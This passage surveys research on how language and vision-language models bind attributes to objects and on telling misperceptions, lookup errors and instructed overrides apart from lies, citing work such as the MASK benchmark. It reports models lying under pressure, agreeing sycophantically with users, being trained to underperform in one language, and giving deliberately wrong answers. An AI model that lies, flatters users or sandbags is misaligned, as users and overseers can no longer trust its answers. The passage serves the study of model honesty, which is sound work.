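The evidence from real models is less clear-cut but supports the same conclusion. Haputhanthri and colleagues measured how similar Qwen2.5-VL-7B's codes were for 16 combinations of colour and letter. The similarities had a correlation of 0.93 with the pattern expected from shared codes and 0.63 with the pattern expected from separate codes. When the model searched for a letter of a particular colour among 49 others, it attended more to distractors that shared a feature with the target than to those that shared none.

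Savietto, Campbell and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Representational Failures in Vision Language Models*, found a related pattern in three models with 7 to 12 billion parameters. They estimated a direction in activation space for each colour, and for combinations of colour and shape. The more two directions overlapped, the more mistakes the models made, or the less confident they were, in searching for objects and comparing colours. The researchers could also make a model describe a red flower as blue by moving the "red" part of every image token to the "blue" direction:

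h′ = h − (h · v_red) v_red + (h · v_red) v_blue

This shows that the directions affect the reported colour, but the evidence that their overlap causes the mistakes is only correlational.

### Pointing to one object at a time

People avoid this kind of interference by attending to objects one at a time. Haputhanthri and colleagues tested whether models can do the same by "pointing", which means writing each object's coordinates before answering. They first studied Molmo-7B, which its developers had trained to point. As the model wrote each pair of coordinates, its attention concentrated on the object there, although nobody had trained the attention directly. Replacing the attention pattern for one object with that for another made the model more likely to write the other object's coordinates. The effect was strongest in layer 19.

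They then trained two versions of Qwen2.5-VL-7B to say whether an image of 50 coloured letters contained a particular target. One answered directly, and the other first pointed to the letters and described them. Both were almost perfect on images like those in training, which had at most one target. The task should be easier when there are several targets, but only the pointing version still did well. The direct version had apparently learned some regularity of the training images instead of how to search.

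Counting gave a similar result. After training on images with up to ten objects, the direct version's accuracy fell to zero on larger numbers, while the pointing version still counted well. The pointing version was less reliable on photographs, where both versions had trouble even with numbers they had seen in training. Writing the coordinates just before each description worked best. Replacing them with dots worked less well, so the benefit doesn't come only from writing a longer answer.

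After this training, the model attended more to the target and much less to distractors. But the method needs examples with the correct coordinates for each new task, and the researchers doubt that this is feasible for a wide range of tasks.

### What image training does to binding in text

Training on images can also change how a model binds words. In *Seeing to Generalize*, a 12-layer transformer was given a list of coloured shapes, then a list that assigned an item to each shape, and had to name the item assigned to, for example, the red shape. After training on text with up to eight shapes, it made no errors on lists of that length, but its average accuracy on longer lists was 37.2 per cent. The researchers continued the training with pictures in place of the first list, and later mixed text back in. Accuracy on long lists of text rose to 69.5 per cent, although the model had never been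 trained on more than eight shapes at once.

Part of the improvement came from practice with longer inputs, since pictures take up many tokens. Adding filler tokens to the text-only training raised accuracy to 57.5 per cent, which accounts for some of the gain but not all of it. The researchers attribute the rest to the model's shift from positional lookup to matching content, which they call symbolic binding. Patching confirmed this shift. They think it happens because a red circle can be anywhere in a picture, so counting positions no longer works and the model has to learn which colour goes with which shape.

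In the text-only model, a colour was hard for a probe to read at the token of the shape it belonged to. The model found the positions of the colour and the shape separately and matched them, so it could answer correctly without representing "green circle" at any one token. The model trained on images copied the colour to the shape's token, where a probe could read it. Probing only the shape's token would wrongly suggest that the text-only model had failed to bind the colour to the shape.

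Released models show a smaller shift. The table gives the strength of content matching relative to positional lookup.

| Generation | Text model | Vision-language model |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2 | 1.38 | 1.50 |
| Qwen 2.5 | 1.22 | 1.28 |
| Qwen 3 | 1.82 | 2.46 |

Qwen3-VL-8B scored 76.0 per cent on text-only retrieval, and Qwen3-8B scored 62.6 per cent. The two models may also differ in other parts of their training, so the controlled experiment is better evidence that training on images improves text-only retrieval.

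### Where the failure happens

Suppose a model describes a red traffic light as green. If the encoder's output doesn't show that the light is red, the model failed to see the colour in a fairly literal sense, and the language model can only guess. If the output contains the right colour in the right place, the language model made the mistake. It may have retrieved information about another object, or retrieved the right colour without using it. A person who did the same would have seen the light correctly but reported it wrongly.

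Veikherman, Ventura and colleagues (2026) estimated how common the two cases are in *Encoded but Unused*. In the models they studied, the image tokens come before the question and cannot attend to it, so whatever a probe reads from those tokens comes from the image. For each wrong answer about an object's colour, material or shape, they tested whether a probe could read both the object and its correct attribute from the image tokens. It could in 84.4 per cent of LLaVA-1.6-7B's errors and 70.0 per cent of Qwen2.5-VL-7B's.

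Since a probe can detect something that isn't there, the researchers also derived a lower bound. They repeated the test on images in which they had made the object harder to see, for example by blurring it. If the probe finds no evidence in 16 per cent of the original errors and in 70 per cent of the degraded ones, the share of errors with the evidence present is at least

1 − 0.16 / 0.70 ≈ 0.77

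This assumes that the probe finds nothing at least as often when the evidence is truly missing as when it is only obscured. With the actual data, the bounds were 77.5 per cent for LLaVA and 61.0 per cent for Qwen. As a further check, the researchers made the models attend more to the object in question. The share of errors this corrected was twice as large when the probe had found the evidence as when it hadn't.

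These probes read the image tokens inside the language model. A positive result is good evidence that the encoder captured the object's colour, because the language model has no other access to the image. A negative result is harder to interpret, because the encoder may have failed to capture the colour, or the language model's early layers may have confused it with another object's. The second case is still an encoding error, since the wrong pairing arises before the question, but the error isn't in the encoder. To tell the two cases apart, researchers have to probe the tokens as they leave the encoder.

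Even there, the result depends on the probe. *Where Do Vision Language Models Fail at 3D Reasoning?* (2026) describes an experiment that kept the encoder fixed and compared two ways of reading out which colour went with which shape. A readout that first selected the relevant patches recovered the pairings, while one that averaged over the whole image did poorly in cluttered scenes. Averaging discards the location information that separates the objects, so its failure is weak evidence about whether the encoder represented the pairings.

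Interventions can separate the two sources of error more directly. If replacing the encoder's tokens with clean ones corrects the answer, but replacing the position ID at the last token does not, the fault probably lies in the encoder. If replacing the position ID alone is enough, the model had the information but looked it up wrongly. Strengthening the encoder's order signal gives a less clear result. This method uses neither the question nor the objects' locations, so it can't supply the answer itself. When it corrects an answer about a photograph, the encoder must already have registered the right order, but too weakly for the language model to rely on.

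## Misperceiving, misreporting and lying

Some of a model's false answers, whether about text or images, are neither misperceptions nor misreports, and a misreport isn't necessarily a lie.

### Four ways to answer "Yes"

The text is again "Greg is a nurse. Laura is a physicist.", and the model answers "Yes" when someone asks whether Laura is a nurse. The four cases differ in which job the model pairs with Laura while reading, which job it has available for her when it answers, and why it answers "Yes".

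| Case | Laura's job after reading | Laura's job when answering | Why the answer is "Yes" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encoding error | Nurse | Nurse | The model paired the names and jobs wrongly |
| Lookup error | Physicist | Nurse | The question retrieved Greg's job |
| Unused binding | Physicist | Physicist | The right job had too little effect on the output, and nothing favoured a false answer |
| Override | Physicist | Physicist | An instruction, a trained habit or a goal favoured a false answer |

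The last two rows differ only in their cause. In an override, the model would have answered "No" without the instruction, habit or goal, whereas an unused binding involves no such influence. An instruction could also act earlier, by directing the lookup to Greg's job. This is still an override, because the right pairing remains available in the context and the instruction causes the answer to depart from it.

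A receptionist with a staff list who gets the same question might misread the list, read the line above Laura's by accident, read the right line but say the wrong word, or give a false answer because a manager asked for one. The receptionist misperceives only in the first case and misreports only in the last. In the other two, the receptionist reads the list correctly and has no reason to say anything false.

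A researcher who had only two groups to choose from and found the right pairing in the activations would wrongly accuse both of the others of misreporting. This could happen often, because the right attribute was readable in most of the wrong answers that Veikherman and colleagues studied, and nothing in their image questions gave the models a reason to answer falsely.

### What a lie requires

Philosophers do not all agree on a definition of lying. The traditional definition, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008), has four conditions: the speaker makes a statement, believes it is false, addresses it to another person, and intends that person to believe it.

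The first and third conditions are fairly easy to apply to a chatbot. "Yes" states that Laura is a nurse, and the user is the addressee. On strict accounts, a speaker must intend to be understood in a certain way even to make a statement, but few researchers who study honesty in models insist on this.

The second condition concerns what the speaker believes, which may differ from the facts. In a story by Sartre, a prisoner tries to mislead his guards by saying that his comrade is hiding in the cemetery. He believes this is false, but the comrade is there. By the traditional definition, the prisoner lied even though what he said was true. A model could do something similar if it wrongly paired Laura with the nurse's job and an instruction then made it answer "No" when asked whether Laura is the nurse. The answer would be correct but contradict what the model represents, so checking it against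 the text would not reveal the misreport.

The fourth condition, an intention to deceive, is the most disputed. A witness who gives false testimony out of fear of the defendant may not expect or want anyone to believe it, yet many philosophers would say that the witness lied. If they are right, lying doesn't require an intention to deceive. For models, it is still useful to distinguish misreporting from lying. A model misreports when an override makes its answer contradict what it represents, and the misreport is a lie only if it is also meant to mislead. Without the requirement of intent, a model that wrote a false sentence at a user's request would be lying to that user.

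It is hard to establish that a model means to mislead. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, compare the problem to a dog that whines at the door as if it needed the toilet and then plays in the garden. The dog may be trying to give its owner a false belief, or it may have learned only that whining opens the door. One test is whether the dog changes its behaviour when the owner is clearly sceptical. Similarly, a model that aims to convince a user that Laura is a nurse should behave differently when the user has the text open and can check. A model with a trained reflex would answer "Yes" in both situations. Reading Laura's job from a single run therefore can't provide evidence of intent, because that evidence comes from comparing situations.

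Another approach defines deception without referring to intention. *When Do Large Language Models Exhibit Unsolicited Deception?* (2025) counts an output as deceptive if it communicates the opposite of a truth available from the training data or context, and if a trusting recipient who acted on it would help achieve the instructed goal. This is easier to measure, but a model may not correctly represent a truth that is available in a text. If a model misread Laura's job and the mistake happened to serve its goal, its output would count as deceptive.

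Deception also doesn't require a false statement. In the encyclopedia's example, Mary's boyfriend asks whether she has seen her former boyfriend Valentino this week. She replies that Valentino has been ill for two weeks, which is true, but she saw him the night before. Berger (2026) found in *Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception* that some of the three open models he tested could reliably mislead in this way. Suppose the text about Laura added that she works in a hospital, and a model answered the question about nursing with "She works in a hospital". Comparing the model's bindings with its answer would reveal no contradiction, even if the answer was misleading.

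### Honesty scored apart from accuracy

A model can be wrong without being dishonest, and many tests of honesty measure how much a model knows. In *The MASK Benchmark*, Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) tried to separate honesty from knowledge. Each of their 1,500 examples concerns a proposition with a known truth value T. The researchers first give the model a prompt that pressures it to state something false, and record its statement S. They then ask about the same proposition three times without pressure, and add two further indirect questions if the answer is yes or no. If the answers are consistent, the researchers treat them as the model's belief B.

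A model lies when its statement differs from its belief, and it is inaccurate when its belief is false. A model that believes a falsehood and repeats it under pressure is therefore honest but inaccurate. Evasive answers don't count as lies, so a model can improve its honesty score by avoiding the question.

Across 27 models, those trained with more computing power tended to be more accurate (a rank correlation of 0.87) but less honest (−0.60). Among the leading models of early 2025, the share of lies ranged from 26.6 per cent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 63 per cent for Grok 2.

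Ren and colleagues use the traditional definition of lying, which includes intent. They build intent into the scenarios rather than testing for it in each case, for example by asking for text that someone could plausibly use to deceive an audience. As a partial check, they later asked GPT-4o, in a way meant to remove the pressure, whether its answers had been truthful. Its replies matched the benchmark's labels in 83.6 per cent of cases. This supports the claim that the model could recognise its statements as false, but is weaker evidence of what it was trying to achieve.

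*Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (2025) explains that one category of the MASK benchmark gives the model facts in a private prompt and encourages it to tell the user something else. This category has no belief questions because the prompt already contains the facts, so the scoring also assumes that the model read them correctly.

Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) build the same assumption into their definition in *Telling FIBS*. They set intent aside and look for *knowing falsehoods*, statements that a model believes to be false. A model counts as believing something if the context contains clear evidence for it, such as a search result or, in our case, the sentence "Laura is a physicist". Under this definition an encoding error is impossible, because any model that had the text and answered "Yes" would count as asserting something it believed to be false.

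It is reasonable to assume that a capable model has bound the details of two short sentences correctly. The assumption is riskier for long lists and for scenes with many similar objects, where models mix up their bindings. With a reliable way to read bindings from activations, researchers could measure them instead of assuming they are correct.

### Instructed lies and harder questions

Two other research definitions try to separate deliberate falsehoods from mistakes. Huan, Prabhudesai and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Lie?*, define lying as knowingly generating falsehoods to achieve an ulterior objective, and contrast it with hallucination, which is unintentional. On questions whose answers the model knows, they measure the two as follows:

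P(hallucination) = 1 − P(truth)

P(lying) = 1 − P(truth | lying intent)

"Lying intent" here means that the prompt contains either an instruction to lie or a goal that lying would serve, such as selling a product no matter what.

Suppose a model names Laura's job correctly 95 per cent of the time, but only 10 per cent when the prompt tells it to lie. Its hallucination rate is 0.05 and its lying rate is 0.90, though the lying rate may include some answers the model would have got wrong anyway. The difference, 0.85, is the net effect of the prompt. It is good evidence of an override, provided the prompt doesn't also change how the model reads the text or looks up the job. In one experiment, Huan and colleagues used only questions on which the model rarely hallucinated and almost always lied when told to, so ordinary mistakes could explain few of the false answers.

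*Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) applies a similar rule to single replies, counting a reply as a lie if the model was told to deceive and gave a wrong answer to a question it otherwise answers correctly. Both definitions take the intent from the prompt, which doesn't always fit the ordinary meaning of lying. One prompt in *Can LLMs Lie?* asks the model to lie about the capital of Australia. A user who wrote that prompt and got the answer "Sydney" would not be misled.

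Wu, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Prompt-Induced Lies*, look for deception that nobody asked for. They give models a list of who can contact whom, with rules for combining these facts, and ask whether one person can reach another. In the same conversation, they also ask a simpler question that depends on the same critical fact. Their deceptive behaviour score is the probability that a model gets the complex question wrong and the simple one right:

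δ = P(complex answer wrong and simple answer right)

The idea is that the simple answer reveals what the model believes and the complex answer is what it chooses to express. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that δ alone can't distinguish deception from a lack of ability that makes the model guess on hard questions. They therefore add a deceptive intention score, which compares accuracy on equally difficult questions whose right answers are "yes" and "no":

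ρ = log [P(correct | right answer is yes) / P(correct | right answer is no)]

A model that guesses at random should have a ρ near zero. A large ρ indicates a consistent preference, though Wu and colleagues say it could also come from a systematic hallucination. They argue that high values on both scores together are strong evidence of deception. They also ask each question in reverse to correct for any general preference for the word "yes".

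However, inability can produce both scores. A model might always recognise a complete chain of contacts but notice a missing link in a long chain only 60 per cent of the time, and otherwise answer that the two people can communicate. If it always answers correctly when asked about the short stretch with the missing link, ρ is log(1/0.6), or about 0.51, and δ on the broken chains is 0.4. Reversing the question doesn't help, because the model overlooks the same missing link. The model is consistently biased and contradicts itself, but it has no aim that a false answer would serve.

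Binding can also fail when a model's information about position is imprecise. For example, a model might know Laura's job from a short text but get it wrong in a list of 20 people. Huan and colleagues' comparison is better at identifying overrides than Wu and colleagues' because it keeps the question the same and changes the reason to answer falsely. Wu and colleagues change the difficulty, which itself causes honest mistakes.

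### Cases that strain the definitions

Suppose a user tells a model to always answer the opposite and then asks whether Laura is a nurse. The answer "Yes" is an override and, taken literally, a misreport. But it is not a lie, because the user knows how to interpret it. The encyclopedia treats some polite untruths similarly, such as a servant telling an unwelcome visitor that "Madam is not at home" when both understand this to mean she doesn't want to see anyone. If a company hid the instruction from the user, the answer would mislead, but it would still be unclear whether the model intended to mislead or only the company did.

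Smith and colleagues found a real case in which following instructions may explain an apparent lie. Gemma 3 27B was asked a question about viruses, told that the right answer would help the user make a bioweapon, and allowed to reply with only a single letter. It often gave a wrong letter and then explained that it was trying to disrupt the user's plan. It may have been looking for a way to refuse within the required format, since a model that wanted the user to believe the wrong answer probably wouldn't have explained itself.

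**Playing a character** makes it harder to tell what a model believes. One MASK prompt casts the model as a secret service agent who has to hide a security breach from the president. Gemini 2.5 Pro assured the president that everything was secure, and narrated its own posture and steady voice like a character's in a novel. MASK would count this as dishonest, but an actor who says the same line on stage isn't lying. When Smith and colleagues told models that they could stop role-playing, the models almost always dropped the persona. But when a prompt told Gemini that it was Qwen, another company's model, getting Gemini to say otherwise was very difficult. They think the prompt may have changed what Gemini believed about itself, in which case its false answers were sincere.

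A story can contain the same ambiguity. Suppose Bob wrongly thinks that Laura is a nurse, and a user asks a model speaking as Bob whether she is one. Answering "Yes" reports Bob's belief correctly and is a mistake only if the user wanted the facts of the story.

A model can also learn **to answer wrongly in only one language**. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) trained models to underperform on maths questions in English but answer normally in other languages. Suppose a model learned to do this with questions about people's jobs. If it represents Laura as a physicist when it reads the English text, but a trained habit changes its answer, it misreports. If the training changed how it pairs names with jobs in English, it makes an encoding error. A correct answer in French doesn't show which happened, because the model may represent the text differently in the two languages.

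Cooney and colleagues therefore count a model's false statement as a lie only if the model believes the contrary in the same context. They point out that some earlier studies counted a model as lying if it held the contrary belief in any context. A model trained to say that the sky is green might still believe otherwise, might have come to believe that it is green, or might have learned a reflex that involves no belief about the sky. They examined seven families of models that other researchers had trained to behave deceptively. For most of these families, they found limited evidence that the models held the beliefs they supposedly lied about.

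**Agreeing with a user** is Wu and colleagues' main illustration of deception. Asked which company developed the first commercial microprocessor, a model answers "Intel". If the user first says they are a loyal AMD customer, it answers "AMD". The user's loyalty is no evidence about who made the first microprocessor, so the model has more likely overridden its belief than changed it. If the user instead wrote, "I met Laura yesterday, and she's a nurse," the context would contain two conflicting claims, and a model that accepted the newer one would be sincere. Ren and colleagues avoid prompts that offer new evidence for this reason. Even a clear override in favour of the user may be only a learned habit of agreeing, which would make it a misreport but not a lie.

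**A stereotype** can cause an error at any stage. If the association between women and nursing makes a model pair Laura with the nurse's job while it reads, that is an encoding error, and its "Yes" agrees with what it represents. If the association leads the model to look up the wrong job, that is a lookup error. If the model has the right job available but a habit of giving stereotypical answers determines its output, that is an override. "Gender bias" therefore describes a cause that can produce several of the four cases. None of them is a lie unless the model also aims to mislead.

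In the simplest case, a model sincerely represents a falsehood. If it mistakenly represents Laura as a nurse and says that she is one, it is wrong but honest. If it had misread the text and then, under pressure, answered "No" when asked whether Laura is a nurse, its answer would be correct but dishonest by MASK's standard.

### Is a represented pairing a belief?

All these judgements treat the pairing inside a model as something like a belief. Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) give reasons to be careful about this in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*. They trained probes on LLaMA-30B to classify statements as true or false. The probes were 81 to 83 per cent accurate on scientific facts, a subject absent from their training data. But on negated versions of such facts, for example "The earth doesn't orbit the sun", accuracy fell to 37 to 41 per cent, which is worse than guessing. Adding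 the original facts and negated statements about companies to the training data raised accuracy on the negated facts to only 53 to 60 per cent. The probes had apparently learned something that coincided with truth in simple statements.

More training data might correct this failure, but Levinstein and Herrmann also have a more general objection. Researchers can label only statements whose truth is well established. Among these, "true" coincides with many other properties, such as "true and commonly believed" or "true and easy to verify online". A probe could detect any of these instead of truth and score just as well.

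Even a perfectly accurate probe might not read a model's beliefs. Levinstein and Herrmann imagine someone who predicts share prices by asking an uncle who is always wrong and reversing his answer. The predictions are accurate and depend entirely on the uncle, but the uncle doesn't believe them or use them when he buys shares. They cite three conditions from the philosopher Jacqueline Harding for activations to represent a property: the activations must carry information about it, the model must use them for its task, and they must be able to misrepresent it.

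Bindings meet these conditions better than the truth probes did. By swapping binding IDs, Feng and Steinhardt showed that a model uses the pairing and that a pairing can be wrong. Coincidence is also less of a problem, since an experimenter can exchange Greg's and Laura's jobs in the text using the same words. It is still a concern, however, because Dai and colleagues also found matching order labels on unrelated items.

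Levinstein and Herrmann reject the argument that a system which only predicts the next word can't track the truth. An investor may care only about profit, but needs accurate beliefs about companies to make money. In the same way, tracking what is true could help a model predict text. Levinstein and Herrmann therefore don't conclude that language models lack beliefs, and they consider it largely an empirical question whether models track the truth.

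Their later work suggests how to answer it. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, propose four criteria, each of which a representation can meet to a greater or lesser degree:

- *Accuracy*: it is mostly right where we would expect the model to be right.
- *Coherence*: it is logically consistent and stays the same when the wording changes but the meaning doesn't.
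- *Uniformity*: one method of reading it works across different subjects.
- *Use*: the model relies on it to produce its output in the way one would expect of a belief.

Bindings do well on accuracy and use, at least in short artificial texts. Coherence has some support, because LLaMA-65B also reasoned from swapped pairings when a question required a further step. The evidence on uniformity is mixed, because binding vectors and readouts transferred much better between some tasks and subjects than between others.

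Smith and colleagues defend a still more permissive view, on which a system has a belief to the extent that attributing it helps predict what the system does. The system does not need a separate internal representation, though having one may be sufficient. If we can predict a model's answers to many different questions about Laura by treating it as believing that she is a physicist, then it has that belief in the relevant sense.

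On the functional view, it is reasonable to call a pairing a belief about what the text says, but this is narrower than a belief that the text is true. A model may need to pair Laura with "physicist" to understand "Laura is a physicist", "Bob thinks Laura is a physicist" and "Laura is not a physicist". It must also represent whether the sentence asserts the pairing, attributes it to someone or denies it. A probe that read only the pairing would miss these differences, much as the truth probes failed on negation. Such a belief may also be short-lived. Herrmann and Levinstein note that a prompt can temporarily update a model's beliefs, and they leave open how stable beliefs must be.

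For questions about a given text, this narrower kind of belief is enough to identify a misreport. Smith and colleagues point out that when a chatbot contradicts itself, there is often no independent action to show which statement it believes. A pairing read from its activations provides evidence that doesn't depend on either statement. To call the misreport a lie, a researcher would also need to know what the model was trying to achieve. Smith and colleagues consider the goals of language models even less certain than those of animals.

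## Do binding failures explain confident false affirmations?

A model that reads "Greg is a nurse. Laura is a physicist." and answers "Yes, Laura is a nurse" may have attached Greg's job to Laura. If binding failures like this explain most confident false affirmations, then most of those affirmations are mistakes and aren't evidence of dishonesty.

Other explanations fit the same answer. The model may tend to say yes to any question, or it may be agreeing with something the user suggested. It may have invented the attribute, in which case it could just as easily have said yes to a job that nobody in the text has. Or an association in its weights, such as the one between women's names and nursing, may have overridden the text.

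### What each explanation predicts

If a text mentions Laura and says that someone else is a nurse, but doesn't mention a pilot, then "Is Laura a nurse?" is about a swapped attribute and "Is Laura a pilot?" is about an absent one. Misbinding can produce a false yes only to the first question, because the text contains no pilot's job to attach to Laura. A general tendency to say yes should affect the answers to both.

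In an invented example, a model says yes to 30 per cent of questions about swapped attributes and 10 per cent of questions about absent ones. A general tendency to say yes could account for 10 points of each rate, leaving 20 points of the swapped-attribute rate unexplained. If that tendency produces a yes on 10 per cent of questions regardless of their content, something else must cause a false yes on 0.20/0.90, or about 22 per cent, of the remaining swapped-attribute questions.

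A model that wrongly affirms that Laura is a nurse has not necessarily misbound the job. It might register that the text mentions a nurse without attaching the job to anyone, and say yes because the word is familiar. Asking whether Laura is a physicist, which is her real job, separates the two cases. A model that has swapped the jobs should say no, while one that only recognises words should say yes.

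| Explanation of the false "Yes" | "Is Laura a physicist?" | "Is Laura a pilot?" | Further test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misbinding | No | No | Correcting the binding inside the model removes the error |
| Recognising words without binding them | Yes | No | Taking the nurse out of the text removes the error |
| Tendency to say yes | Yes | Yes | The error disappears if "yes" becomes the right answer |
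| Agreement with the user | Depends on the user | Depends on the user | A neutral question removes the error |
| Invention | Either | Often yes | Taking the nurse out of the text changes nothing |
| Stored association | Either | Usually no | A different name removes the error |

Misbinding should also become more common as the number of similar entities grows, and the wrong attribute should often come from a neighbour, since positional lookup is diffuse in the middle of a long list. An increase in errors with more entities is weak evidence of misbinding by itself, because errors can also increase on questions that require no binding. Chodavarapu (2026), in *What Does Hard-Negative Fine-Tuning Teach Multimodal Large Language Models?*, asked LLaVA-1.5-7B whether a colour was present in simple drawings, and the error rate rose from 6 per cent with one shape to 42 per cent with five.

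### A general tendency to say yes

Some vision-language models say yes far too often. Chan, Suresh and colleagues (2026), in *System-Mediated Attention Imbalances Make Vision-Language Models Say Yes*, tested LLaVA-1.5-7B on several sets of yes-or-no questions. Where half of the right answers are "yes", their figures also reveal how often the model said yes wrongly:

false-yes rate = share of yes answers − accuracy + 0.5

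| What the false questions ask about | Yes answers | Accuracy | False-yes rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| An absent object chosen at random | 49.7% | 90.4% | 9.3% |
| An absent object that is common in the dataset | 52.1% | 88.0% | 14.1% |
| An absent object that would suit the scene | 57.9% | 82.2% | 25.7% |
| A caption with a small change | 92.0% | 57.5% | 84.5% |
| A caption with its words in a different order | 95.4% | 53.4% | 92.0% |

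A fixed tendency to say yes can't explain a range from 9 to 92 per cent in one model, although the tasks also differ in other ways. In the first three rows, an object that suits the scene drew 16 points more false yeses than a random one, though neither was in the picture. Differences in plausibility could also produce a gap between swapped and absent attributes, so a researcher would have to make both equally plausible before attributing that gap to misbinding.

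The model's answers on the reordered captions look like a failure to bind. It accepted 99 per cent of the true captions and 92 per cent of the false ones, so it seems to have responded to the words in each caption but not to how they were combined. If it had swapped the objects' roles, it would have rejected the true captions.

Chan and colleagues suggest that the model relies on a coarse summary of the image and defaults to yes when the summary doesn't settle the question. In the last eight layers, they shifted attention from the tokens before the image, such as the system message, to the image and the question. False yeses to reordered captions fell from 92 to 67.5 per cent. Correct yeses also fell, from 99 to 83 per cent, so part of the improvement came from the model answering yes less often. If this account is right, poor binding leaves the model unable to distinguish who has what, and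 its tendency to answer yes then produces the false affirmation.

A tendency to say yes can also widen a gap that it didn't create. In the invented example, suppose the tendency multiplies the odds of a yes by 4.5. Without it, the false-yes rates would be 8.7 per cent for swapped attributes and 2.4 per cent for absent ones, and the gap would shrink from 20 points to about 6.

Models that process only text are often biased towards "no" instead. *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) found this bias in English, whether "no" meant agreement or disagreement, and *RBCorr* (2026) found a moderate bias towards "no" in all the models it tested. In *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026), the direction of the bias depended on the model. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) found different kinds of bias across ten frontier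 models. Training can also reverse the direction, as *VaPR* (2025) did with several vision-language models. A researcher therefore has to measure the bias in the model that gave the false answer.

### Agreement with the user

A user who asks "Laura is a nurse, right?" signals which answer they expect, unlike one who asks "Is Laura a nurse?" *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026) cites work by Laban and colleagues in which models changed an average of 46 per cent of their answers when asked only "are you sure?", across ten models and seven tasks. It also cites evidence that how much models agree with a user depends on whether the user asks a question or makes an assertion.

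Researchers usually test for this effect by asking the model a question twice. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) measures "regressive sycophancy", the rate at which a model abandons a correct answer after the user pushes back. *Evaluating Sycophancy in Chinese Large Language Models on Factual Questions* (2026) also lets the models answer "Uncertain", which distinguishes a model that switches to the user's false answer from one that only abandons the correct one.

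Asking the same question before and after a user's claim works well for bindings, because the claim can't change how the model encoded the two earlier sentences. If the model answers correctly at first and wrongly after the claim, an encoding error is an unlikely cause. But "Laura is a nurse, right?" also adds a second pairing to the context, and the model may retrieve that one by mistake. Asking only "are you sure?" avoids this problem because it mentions no job.

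A model can also agree with a user because its binding is weak. *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (2026) reserves "sycophancy" for agreeing with a claim that the model knows to be false, and uses only facts that the model judges correctly. *It's Not Always Sycophancy* (2026) measures how conformity varies with the model's uncertainty. If a model has only a weak record of Laura's job from a list of 20 people, it has little basis for rejecting a job that a user suggests.

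### Stored associations and inventions

Stored knowledge can interfere less with what a passage says when the people in it are made up. *Shaping the Document, Not the Model* (2026) reports that models almost always adopt what a passage states when they have no prior belief about the subject. No stored fact contradicts "Laura is a physicist" if Laura is made up, so only a general association could override it.

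*When Visual Signals Mislead* (Zhang, Zhan and Wang, 2026) tested this explanation by asking three models of 3 to 7 billion parameters whether objects in photographs had attributes that they lacked, for example whether a denim jacket was leather. The models wrongly said yes to 32 to 47 per cent of the colour questions and 16 to 26 per cent of the material questions. The researchers then replaced each photograph with a plain grey image to measure how strongly the words alone favoured a yes. This preference predicted the false yeses with 58.5 to 59 per cent accuracy, barely better than the 57.9 per cent from always guessing the more common outcome.

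They also report that the "visual signal" predicts false yeses very well. This is much weaker evidence than it appears, because they define that signal as the model's preference for yes over no when it sees the photograph, and a false yes is a case in which that preference is positive. The grey-image result is more informative. Colour words with a stronger pull towards yes had more false yeses, with a correlation of 0.42, but material words showed no such link. A grey image also can't reveal associations that the scene itself triggers.

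Stored associations dominate when one answer is much more plausible than the others. Chodavarapu asked six models which of three statements described a relationship in a photograph, such as the one between a man and his trousers. When a grey image replaced the photograph, the models still chose correctly 66 to 95 per cent of the time. Tests of binding therefore need combinations that are about equally plausible.

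To tell whether a model invented a claim, one has to look for a source. *Tokengeist* (2026) does this for conversations with agents, models that carry out tasks with software tools. It separates errors that distort or misuse earlier information from invented claims, which nothing in the conversation supports. In one error that could be traced to a source, an agent said an appointment ended at 2:00 PM although the tool had returned 2:00 AM.

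### Colours copied from a neighbouring object

*InstaBind-Lite* (Xu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) applies the same idea to images. Its benchmark has 524 images with groups of three to six similar objects in different colours, such as a row of cars. If the leftmost car is blue and another is red, calling the leftmost car "red" counts as misbinding. Calling it "green" when the group has no green car counts as an out-of-set hallucination.

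| Model | Misbinding, share of all answers | Misbinding, share of wrong answers | Out-of-set, share of all answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 34.0% | 74.5% | 7.9% |
| MiniCPM-V-2.6 | 19.0% | 65.8% | 7.1% |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 18.6% | 67.1% | 6.9% |
| InternVL3-8B | 14.0% | 60.1% | 7.4% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 13.7% | 56.6% | 7.1% |
| Qwen3-VL-Plus (commercial) | 9.3% | 50.4% | 7.5% |
| Gemini-3.5-Flash (commercial) | 5.8% | 29.2% | 9.7% |

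The abstract gives average misbinding rates of 19.84 per cent for the open models and 7.55 per cent for the commercial ones, and both averages match the results for the individual models. LLaVA-1.5, by far the oldest open model, raises the open-model average, which is 16.3 per cent without it. In Gemini, out-of-set answers were more common than misbinding.

These are not rates of false affirmation, because they combine 3,546 verification questions, such as "Is the middle car red?", with 6,034 others. The paper doesn't report results for the verification questions separately, but the averages remain about as high without that group. On the 4,261 questions that ask for a colour, misbinding averaged 21.0 per cent in the open models and 8.0 per cent in the commercial ones.

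About 81 per cent of the misbindings with an identifiable source came from the object next to the right one. Because most groups have only three objects, picking a wrong object at random would have produced a figure of about 60 per cent. The wording of the questions may account for some of the remaining difference. "What color is the car to the right of the red car?" includes a neighbour's colour, so a model that just repeats "red" counts as copying from a neighbour.

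Xu and colleagues also cropped the images around the target object. On the colour questions, misbinding fell from 34 to 15 per cent in LLaVA-1.5 and from 22 to 11 per cent in MiniCPM-V, as expected if nearby objects interfere. It hardly changed in InternVL3 and rose slightly in the commercial models. Even with cropped images, 9 to 16 per cent of the answers matched another object in the group. Some crops still showed part of a neighbour, but a model that misjudges a colour will also sometimes name a neighbour's colour by chance. The misbinding rates therefore probably include some simple colour-recognition errors.

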